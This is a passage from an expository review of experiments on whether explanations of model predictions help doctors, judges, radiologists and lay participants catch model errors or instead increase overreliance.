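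Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this evidence suggestive. The record contained only the symptom that the triage nurse judged most important, but the doctor could ask whether the pain was crushing or came on with a cough. Doctors who seem to give chest pain too much weight may partly be responding sensibly to their patients' answers.

Telling doctors to test less would not correct the error, because doctors on the shifts that tested least were more reluctant to test everybody and no better at choosing whom to test. They tested 0.4 percent of low-risk patients, compared with 3.0 percent on the shifts that tested most. But they also tested only 5.8 percent of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3 percent.

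### What judges respond to in a photograph

Chest pain was already a named item in the hospital's data, but some factors that sway people have not been named, and researchers can't measure their influence until someone identifies them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a way to identify such factors and tried it on judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that a defendant will flee or commit another crime.

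A neural network trained on police photographs taken after arrest ("mug shots") predicted the judge's decision, not the defendant's behaviour. Its AUC was 0.625 from the photograph alone, compared with 0.780 for a model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and sex. Judges jailed 23.3 percent of defendants overall. They jailed the quarter of defendants whose photographs had the highest predicted chance of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the lowest quarter. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was only 4.8 points.

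Perhaps the face is a clue to risk, and the judges were right to use it. Testing this runs into selective labels again, because the data showed rearrests only for released defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan instead calculated how strong the clue would have to be. One unit on the network's scale went with a rise of 0.70 in the rate of jailing, and one unit of predicted rearrest risk with a rise of 0.61. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, one unit of the face score should therefore go with 0.70/0.61 = 1.14 units of rearrest. Among released defendants, it went with 0.61. For the figure across all defendants to reach 1.14, the unknown figure *A* for the jailed would have to satisfy

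0.767 × 0.61 + 0.233 × *A* = 1.14,

which makes *A* about 2.9, nearly five times the figure for the released. The highest and lowest quarters of jailed defendants would then differ in rearrest risk by 59 percentage points, whereas people arrested for serious and minor crimes differ by 7.8. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime, though, since police may also react to faces.

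A judge who knows that the face matters still doesn't know what to stop reacting to. To see whether a heat map could show this, Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that estimates age from a photograph. The map highlighted almost the whole face, because age affects nearly every part of it. As with the X-rays, even a map that highlighted one spot would not have shown what about that spot mattered.

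They produced pairs of artificial faces instead, in five steps.

1. A second network learned to generate realistic mug shots. It trained against a third network that tried to tell its pictures from real ones.
2. Starting from one artificial face, the software altered it little by little to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, while keeping it a believable face. In one pair, the prediction went from 13 percent to 41 percent.
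3. Fifty-four people recruited online each looked at 50 such pairs, guessed which face had the higher prediction and learned whether they were right. They began at about chance, and after 30 pairs they were right 67 percent of the time.
4. They described the difference in their own words, and nearly 40 percent named the same thing, which was how well-groomed the person looked.
5. Another 343 people rated the real photographs for grooming, without knowing the predictions. Better-groomed defendants had lower predicted chances of jail.

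The last step matters because people can see patterns where there are none, and the ratings confirmed that this one was real. The researchers also tested the procedure on age, where they already knew the answer. People picked the older face 97.8 percent of the time, and 81.5 percent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Ludwig and Mullainathan then trained a new network on defendants matched for grooming and repeated the process. This time people named a wide or heavy face. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the thinnest-faced quarter. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

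These are correlations, and the researchers leave it to later work to test whether grooming itself changes judges' decisions. In a supporting experiment, people who played the judge saw criminal records paired with randomly altered faces and were more likely to jail someone who looked unkempt or thin-faced. The description is also far from complete. People can't name a pattern they have no concept for, and grooming alone accounted for only about 2.5 percent of the variation in the network's predictions.

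### Whether a model's reasons would correct these errors

Neither study showed a model's reasons to a doctor or judge. Their findings do suggest what would happen to some common displays.

If a patient has chest pain but a low overall risk, a SHAP display would still list chest pain among the reasons for a higher score, correctly, because chest pain does raise the risk. A doctor already inclined to test would see her reason confirmed. She needs to know that the rest of the record lowers the risk by more, and she could learn that from the score alone.

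When a high-risk patient has no striking symptom, the evidence that doctors neglect consists of many small items. If a display lists only the five largest contributions, most of them may well be among the 49 variables that doctors already use. Adding up the contributions by category would work better here. For example, a line showing that the patient's past laboratory results together raise his risk by six points would direct attention to the kind of evidence that doctors underweight.

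An explanation of a risk score could not help the judges, because a model that uses the charge, age and criminal record would give no reasons that involve faces. A list of the model's features could even do harm, because a judge who saw that appearance wasn't on it might treat the defendant's unkempt look as information the model lacks and depart from the score. To correct her, someone would have to show her a pattern in her own decisions.

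### Explanations that people read, and those they skip

A display can redirect attention only if people look at it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, from data such as grades and debts. None were experts in student support. In each of 15 cases, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others were shown which features had most influenced the suggestion, as coloured highlights in the data, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

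The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73 percent. Participants were right 65.5 percent of the time before seeing its suggestion and 72.3 percent after, so they would have done about as well by always following it. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 48 percent of the time if the AI was right and 34 percent if it was wrong.

People changed their minds much more often when they saw a paragraph or bar chart. Spillner and colleagues describe people with a text explanation as 6.5 times as likely to switch as people with none, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If 40 percent would switch without an explanation, 81 percent would switch with one, about twice as many. The estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from 2 to 22. The table shows how often people in some of the groups switched to the AI's answer.

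| Explanation and participants | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no earlier experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text, some experience | 51% | 37% |
| Bar chart, some experience | 53% | 59% |

The text persuaded the first group to switch almost as readily when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People with some experience of AI used the text better, though they still rejected about half of the correct suggestions. The bar chart misled this group more often than it helped. Spillner and colleagues compared these small groups only after seeing the data. The text and bar charts came from a second round of the study, which used a different AI from the first, so the form of the explanation may not be the only cause of these results.

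People who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to give it up. Spillner and colleagues suspect that these people had become attached to their answer, but they may have had better reasons for it. If attachment is the cause, asking doctors to record a judgement before they see the model's output would help protect them from bad advice but also make them more likely to ignore good advice. In a 2022 clinical imaging experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Spillner and colleagues cite, participants who decided first did agree with the AI less often.

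Participants paid much less attention when the AI agreed with them. They spent about half as long on the final choice as when it disagreed, and in 45 percent of all cases they spent less than five seconds. In one case, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent did not follow it. Some may have read it and taken it for a mistake, and the researchers admit they hid it too well. It was also the easiest of the 15 cases, and everyone who was shown the instruction had already chosen the answer the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read on.

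People thus had a reason to look at the explanation when the model disagreed with them, and it could then show them a fact they had neglected. When the model agreed with them, they seem to have taken this as confirmation, whatever the explanation contained. If a doctor thinks that a patient with asthma and pneumonia can go home, and the model also rates him "low risk", she may never read the line that gives his asthma as the reason.

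## Experiments with general participants

To isolate the effect of transparency, an experimenter needs to give everyone the same predictions and change only how much of the calculation they see, because a difference in accuracy between a readable model and a black box could also affect how people use them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

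### The apartment with three bathrooms

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. For each apartment they saw eight features: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. They had help from a linear regression, which predicts the price as a weighted sum of the features.

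Four groups of participants had help from a model, and a fifth had none. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants saw either its calculation or a black box. People who saw the two-feature model's calculation could read, for example, that each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price and each square foot added $1,000. Both models explained 82 percent of the variation in prices, and with one exception, the researchers used only apartments for which the two gave the same rounded prediction.

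The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature model's calculation were the best at guessing its output, so they understood it better. They also said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, their estimates were as far from the model's as those of people with the eight-feature black box. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model itself.

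The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people could catch a large error. They invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. The groups that had a model estimated the apartment's price too high compared with the group that had none, and people who could see the calculation stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not.

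The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the model's calculation made larger errors in estimating this apartment's actual price, but the groups didn't differ detectably in how far they moved away from the model's price. The evidence that transparency made it harder for people to correct the model's mistakes therefore comes mainly from the apartment with three bathrooms.

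In the second experiment, 750 new participants saw prices divided by ten, close to those in the rest of the country. The results were much the same, so they were not peculiar to New York prices. In both experiments, people who saw all eight terms of the calculation were the worst at guessing the model's output, followed it least and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered results.

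These results count against the first of the four claims for transparency, that a person who sees how a result came about can catch results that look wrong. Participants could see the faulty rule on the screen, and most people know something about apartment prices, yet seeing the rule made participants less likely to correct the error. But the researchers had seen from the same numbers that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments to produce that error. They were looking for a weakness in the rule, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

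### Estimating first, or seeing a warning

The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, measured how far people moved towards the model. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and ends at $1.2 million has moved halfway, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5. In general,

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

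This measure showed no difference between the simple visible model and the eight-feature black box. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no difference either.

The result for the unusual apartments did change. People who saw the calculation now corrected the model's errors about as well as people who did not. To measure the weight of advice, the researchers had asked for estimates of all twelve apartments before mentioning a model, so participants had already considered an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms without seeing a formula. They could also see their earlier estimate when they gave their final one.

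In the first two experiments, the number participants had in front of them was their own guess of the model's output. People who knew the formula guessed correctly that the model would predict a high price. The others guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. Both groups may then have stayed near their guesses, a tendency known as anchoring.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants and only the two-feature model, left out the guessing step to test whether anchoring on that guess was the whole explanation. People who saw the calculation still corrected the model less, both on the earlier apartment and on an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, so the guess can't have been the only cause.

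Half the participants saw a red message above and below each odd apartment, pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants departed further from the model's price, and how far they departed did not differ significantly between those who saw the calculation and those who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload, meaning that the figures in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the message also asked people to consider the layout. A participant who had noticed the three bathrooms but trusted the formula might have lowered her estimate only because of that request.

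Both remedies are easy to try. A hospital could have doctors write down their own estimates first, and its software could flag patients unlike those in the training data. The flag is useful only if the software can recognise an unusual case, since nobody has written warnings for real patients in advance, as the researchers did for these apartments.

In an early pilot of the third experiment, participants saw the model's two-feature calculation for earlier apartments and then estimated the prices of new ones. Their first estimates were closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned its prices per bathroom and per square foot. This would help them if the rule was right, but a doctor who worked with the pneumonia model for a month might learn its asthma rule in the same way.

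### A list of features instead of a formula

People can benefit more from being told much less about a model. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, and they gave the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked.

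To see why this is a mistake, suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, and a manager who always averages its forecast with their own expects 140.

| Why the manager says 140 | Best estimate | Her average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows about a promotion worth 40 units, which the algorithm doesn't | 140 | 120 | 20 too low |
| She misjudged facts that the algorithm also used | 100 | 120 | 20 too high |

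Fixed averaging produces overreliance in one case and underreliance in the other, so telling someone who does it to trust the algorithm more, or less, would correct only half of their errors. In the first experiment, it raised prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

In the second experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong told people which features the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25 percent, even though the algorithm remained a black box. In the third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and instead adjust the algorithm's figure only for their private information, and error fell by 34 percent.

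This is compatible with the apartment experiments, where transparency did nothing or did harm, because the studies tested different things. Even the apartment participants with a black box had to answer a question about how many features the model used before they could begin, so those experiments tested what the formula adds for people who already know something about the inputs. Balakrishnan and her colleagues tested the list of inputs itself, which shows people whether the algorithm already takes into account what they know.

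The list would not have helped much with the three bathrooms. It contained both the number of bedrooms and the number of bathrooms, since the eight-feature model received both, but nobody could tell from it that the model wrongly ignored how the two combine.

The demand task was also unusually favourable to feature lists, because the experimenters made sure that some participants had valuable facts that the algorithm lacked. The 25 percent figure comes from that setting, and the gain would probably be smaller for people with little to add to the model.

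### Better than the person, or better than the model

In the apartment experiments, people did better with a model than without one but worse than the model alone. Researchers could call this arrangement a success if they reported only the first comparison, or a failure if they reported only the second. For example, suppose a person alone is right in 60 percent of cases, a model in 80 percent and the two together in 74 percent. Having the model has raised the person's accuracy by 14 points, but letting the person override it has lowered accuracy by 6 points compared with the model alone.

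*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 74 studies that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together, on tasks from classifying images to writing code. People generally did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence figures changed these overall results.

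In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 studies and attribute part of the result to the studies' design. In a typical study, people judged 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out whether they had been right. Only ten studies had conditions that gave this feedback. Without it, people can't learn to recognise the AI's mistakes, even when they are given explanations.

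The table shows how the combination compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations, with 95 percent intervals. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The estimate for explanations without feedback is reliably negative. The estimate for explanations with feedback is promising, but it rests on only 24 of the 370 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger, Burton and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding a different study characteristic, and the direction of the results held. They still call for experiments that vary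 feedback directly.

Even if feedback makes explanations useful, many professionals get little of it. Judges get no feedback on the defendants they jail, and doctors may not hear what happened to patients they sent home.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who teamed up with AI systems in quiz tournaments, where feedback comes quickly. Most of the systems were built on language models from 2024 and 2025. Teams agreed on an answer, saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. They did better than either the people or the AI alone, and their rate of wrong answers fell from 28 to 18 percent over the rounds. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed. Trivia also suits this kind of teamwork, because players may recognise a right answer they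 could not have produced.

### Written explanations from language models

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis predate AI explanations written in fluent prose. In three experiments from 2026, language models wrote an explanation for each answer, and the researchers recorded what people did when the model was right and when it was wrong.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people online to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, supplied predictions that were right for about two-thirds of the students and three-quarters of the adults. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

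People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Stronger persuasion didn't make them follow it more often still, and the most extreme version may have put people off. Accuracy didn't change detectably in any group. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because participants who had an explanation accepted more correct predictions, but their acceptance of wrong predictions rose by as much or more, so they made fewer corrective overrides.

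In this experiment, participants learned after every case whether their answer was correct. If Berger, Burton and colleagues are right, the explanations should have had a good chance of helping. Twenty test cases may be too few to learn from, but the result doesn't support the idea that feedback and an explanation are enough to help.

The two other experiments allow a closer comparison. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people online checked eight claims with help from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open language model. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was right about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict and how certain it was, a second also read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its answer on, and chose whether to use the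 AI's verdict or do more research.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars, but were not dealers, whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. GPT-5.1, a language model from 2025, gave advice that was right in 75 percent of cases. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also read written explanations, or saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone, or did both.

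| Task and display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claims: verdict and certainty only | 73% | 64% |
| Claims: reasons for the verdict | 76% | 61% |
| Claims: reasons for the certainty | 71% | 68% |
| Cars: overall advice only | 68% | 44% |
| Cars: advice split by source | 72% | 36% |
| Cars: explanation | 72% | 40% |
| Cars: split advice and explanations | 77% | 35% |

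Within each task, the displays that led people to accept more correct advice also tended to lead them to accept more wrong advice. In the task about claims, the differences between displays could easily be due to chance. In the task about cars, people made the right decision 61.8 percent of the time when they saw only the overall advice and 66.9 percent of the time with the fullest display. Almost all of that gain came from following the AI more often, and they would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had always followed it.

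These participants were far from improving on the AI. To do so with a model that is right 75 percent of the time, people have to override wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they override correct advice. The ratio was 1.4 for participants who saw only the overall advice and 1.6 for those with the fullest display. In the fact-checking experiment, it was about 2.4 in all three groups. That was enough because the AI there was wrong half the time, so the ratio only had to exceed 1.

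The fact-checkers may have been better at telling right advice from wrong because they could check it, which would fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to verify. Nearly two-thirds of the fact-checkers opened both documents for every claim. In the pilot of an earlier version of the task, which asked whether each claim was true or false, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. But every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't measure their effect. Choosing "do more research" is also easier than declaring the AI wrong.

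Participants also checked less when they could read explanations. Of those who saw only the verdict and certainty, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who could read explanations. Participants seem to have treated the explanations as summaries of the documents, which saves time if the summaries are accurate. In this experiment, they did not accept wrong advice significantly more often.

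### When two assessments agree

Mishra and colleagues found that showing participants separate assessments of the photographs and the technical data made a difference mainly when the two agreed. In those cases, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 71 to 80 percent and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25 percent. When the assessments disagreed, showing this changed almost nothing, although the researchers had expected the split advice to help most there because a conflict might warn people to look harder.

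The researchers had selected the advertisements so that the overall advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments matched, so agreement was no reason for confidence in this experiment. Nobody told the participants this, and in ordinary life two matching opinions are usually a good sign. But both assessments came from the same language model, which can make the same mistake about a car's photographs and its mileage.

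The trivia players made a similar error. Gor and colleagues found that when one of the players' two AI teammates repeated the team's wrong answer, the players failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. A hospital display could mislead a doctor in this way if it showed three green ticks, from the scan, the blood tests and the notes, but a single model produced all three.

### What people compare an explanation with

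People need some knowledge of their own to compare with an AI's explained answer before they can reject it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to think aloud while they judged AI predictions. The researchers distinguished intuitions about the right answer, about which features matter and about where the AI is likely to fail.

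With the one-bedroom apartment, it could have helped a participant to feel that the price was absurd, to doubt that a third bathroom is worth as much as the first, or to suspect that a formula would go wrong on a strange layout. Seeing the calculation is most directly relevant to the doubt about the bathroom, but only a participant who stops to question the $350,000 figure will have that doubt.

Chen and colleagues found that explanations listing important features increased overreliance, while explanations showing similar past cases led to better decisions. People can compare their own judgement with a similar case whose outcome is known, but a list of plausible features gives them little reason to object. Mishra and colleagues cite the study for the view that reliance depends more on being able to check a claim independently than on getting an explanation.

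Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such designs with online participants and a simulated AI. In one, people had to decide for themselves before the AI's answer appeared. The designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best. The third apartment experiment fits this result, since the formula no longer hampered people who had made their own estimates first.

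Deciding first also makes people reluctant to change their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of decisions made with and without AI, on subjects including skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgement, they kept their answer 80 percent of the time if the AI was wrong, but adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right.

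### Combining independent judgements

Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose combining human and AI decisions in a way that means nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI decide separately, and if they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. They simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, and compared the results with what people had actually decided with AI advice.

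The independent procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Four of the datasets also included people who had received explanations, in 16 conditions. The independent procedure was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of these conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task in which people on their own were right only 51 percent of the time.

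A little arithmetic shows why the quality of the people matters. Let *h* be the chance that a person is right alone and *a* the chance that the AI is right, and suppose their errors are unrelated. The final decision is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person is too. That makes the accuracy

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

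If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, the procedure beats it only when people are right more than two-thirds of the time. When people are right 70 percent of the time, the procedure is right 82.6 percent of the time, better than either alone. When people are right 51 percent of the time, the procedure is right only 66 percent of the time, and using the AI alone would be far better.

In practice the errors are related, because some cases are hard for everybody. The second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47 percent of the disagreements where it was wrong, but supported it in 71 percent of those where it was right. The procedure was therefore about 10 percentage points more accurate than people who received advice when the AI was right, and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. In 100 cases, it would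 produce roughly eight more right decisions where the AI was right and three fewer where it was wrong. The advantage would disappear if a missed AI error did about three times as much harm as a mistaken override.

The comparison also somewhat favors the independent procedure, which uses a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, while the person with advice works alone. It is a simulation, and in practice people might take less care over their own answer if they know that a colleague may break the tie.

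Still, it is a harder test of explanations than the usual comparison with unexplained advice. For most of these tasks, asking someone who had not seen the AI's answer worked better than explaining that answer.

### What lay participants and small stakes leave unknown

Most of these participants were amateurs at their task, and professionals could do better or worse. An estate agent would probably notice immediately that three bathrooms is odd for a one-bedroom apartment, even without seeing the model's formula. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice. But the experienced trivia players ignored a correct AI answer more often than they gave up their own correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Expertise may therefore reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, and the balance between them depends on how good the model is.

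The participants also had very little at stake. Those in the apartment experiments received a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, and the car buyers a fixed £2.50, so careless answers didn't reduce their pay. Someone who will have to explain a child's death to an inquiry might study the model's reasons much more closely, or she might follow the model more readily because she could point to its recommendation if things went wrong. Flat-fee experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

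Mistakes were far more common in these experiments than they are in many professionals' work. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the cars and half of the claims, and two of the twelve apartments were unusual. Someone who reviews hundreds of correct outputs between errors has less reason to stay alert. As the override threshold shows, she also needs to be much more selective about overriding the model to improve on it.

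Finally, apart from the demand experiments, these tasks gave people almost no information that the model lacked. Participants judged a car from the same photographs and specifications that the model had, so when they overrode it, they were usually relying on their own interpretation of the same facts. In practice, a buyer at the dealer's yard can also listen to the engine, and an emergency doctor can also watch her patient try to stand up.

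## Experiments with clinicians

Doctors who look at chest X-rays every week should be better than online volunteers at noticing when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized study that tested this with deliberately faulty models.

### Heat maps that highlighted the bones

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. In an online survey, they read about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs could no longer exchange enough oxygen and carbon dioxide. Each case included the symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) had each contributed to the respiratory failure.

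*Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, a trade-press report from MDedge, gives the order of the nine cases. The first two came without a model's predictions, to measure how well participants did alone. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly chose about half the participants to see a heat map on the X-ray as well as the model's prediction.

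The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high chance of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. On one patient's X-ray, its heat map highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs.

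The table shows how often participants' diagnoses were right, as AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the heat maps raised it by about two. That gain could easily be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left participants less accurate than they were with no model.

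Participants could have recovered the whole loss without any special skill by ignoring predictions they distrusted and working from the chart and the X-ray, as they had in the first two cases. But MDedge reports that participants mainly lost specificity, which means they more often diagnosed diseases that the patients didn't have.

Half of the predictions in this study came from biased models, but a hospital's own model would presumably be biased for fewer patients. With heat maps, participants gained 4.4 points from the standard model and lost 9.1 from the biased ones, so a mixture of the two would help them if fewer than about a third of the predictions were biased. Without heat maps, the limit would be about a fifth. The heat maps may therefore have been useful, but both limits are rough because the differences they depend on are uncertain.

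### Why clinicians did not act on the clue

Jabbour told MDedge that her team thought the heat maps were obvious, because the biased models focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness. The team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

The clue may have been much less obvious to participants. They had to notice that the colour lay on the bones, infer that the model was not using the lungs, and conclude that its prediction was not evidence for or against pneumonia. They could have failed at any step. In the University of Michigan's account, Jabbour similarly says that a clinician has to understand both an explanation and what it is communicating.

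Most participants (66.7 percent, according to AuntMinnie) also did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone who doesn't know that a model can mistake age for illness may see a highlighted spine and assume that the software has found something subtle, rather than recognise a sign of that mistake. Hegselmann's team caught itself giving its algorithm the same benefit of the doubt when a curve was hard to interpret. Heat maps of sound models can also highlight irrelevant things, as the planted hospital tags showed.

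The wrong predictions were also believable. An 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia, so "pneumonia likely" gave participants little reason to inspect the heat map. They would probably have looked more closely at a prediction that clashed with the rest of the chart.

The participants treat patients and do not specialise in reading images, so radiologists might have done better. They were also younger than average for their profession, and a web survey is easier to rush than a real diagnosis.

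### A plain answer, a list or a chain of reasoning

Unlike heat maps, written explanations name the finding that supports a diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of written explanation on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist read a few lines of text and one or two CT or MRI scans for each of the same 20 patients, then typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing one from a menu.

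One group worked without advice. The other three received advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, which was given the same text and scans. The first of these groups got a plain answer with little or no explanation, the second got a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third got a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

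| Format | GPT-4 right | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Matched GPT-4 when it was right | Matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The change in accuracy is relative to the radiologists who worked alone. The last two columns give ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases with correct GPT-4 explanations from those with incorrect ones. For step-by-step reasoning, every wrong diagnosis came with a wrong explanation, so there is only one figure.

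Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw a plain answer and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures don't support this very well, because radiologists who read the reasoning gave the model's wrong answer about as often as those who saw a plain answer. The clearer difference is that they agreed with the model more often when it was right.

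GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One extra correct answer in 20 is worth 5 percentage points. If radiologists adopted that answer nine times out of ten and would otherwise have missed the diagnosis, it would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

The researchers checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Accuracy in those cases was 89.6 percent with the plain answer, 95.8 with the list and 94.0 with the reasoning, compared with 77.6 for radiologists working alone. Spitzer and colleagues point out that the second check excludes the cases in which the model's help mattered most. The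 study gives good support for asking a language model to reason step by step, but it is weak evidence that people use the reasoning to catch the model's mistakes.

The list's poor result is more striking, because the list was meant to encourage doctors to consider alternatives. Length can't explain the result, since the lists averaged 209 words and the reasoning 189. But the alternatives were mostly unhelpful. The correct diagnosis was first on the list in 13 cases and second in three, and in the other four all five suggestions were wrong.

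Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five diagnoses narrows what a doctor considers, because a longer list looks more complete. A doctor who doubts a single diagnosis has to think of another, whereas one given a list may just choose from it. A radiologist can also check the reasoning behind a single diagnosis, for example by looking for the bright rim cited as evidence that a lesion is an abscess. A list can include a plausible reason for each of five diagnoses without showing why the first is better than the second.

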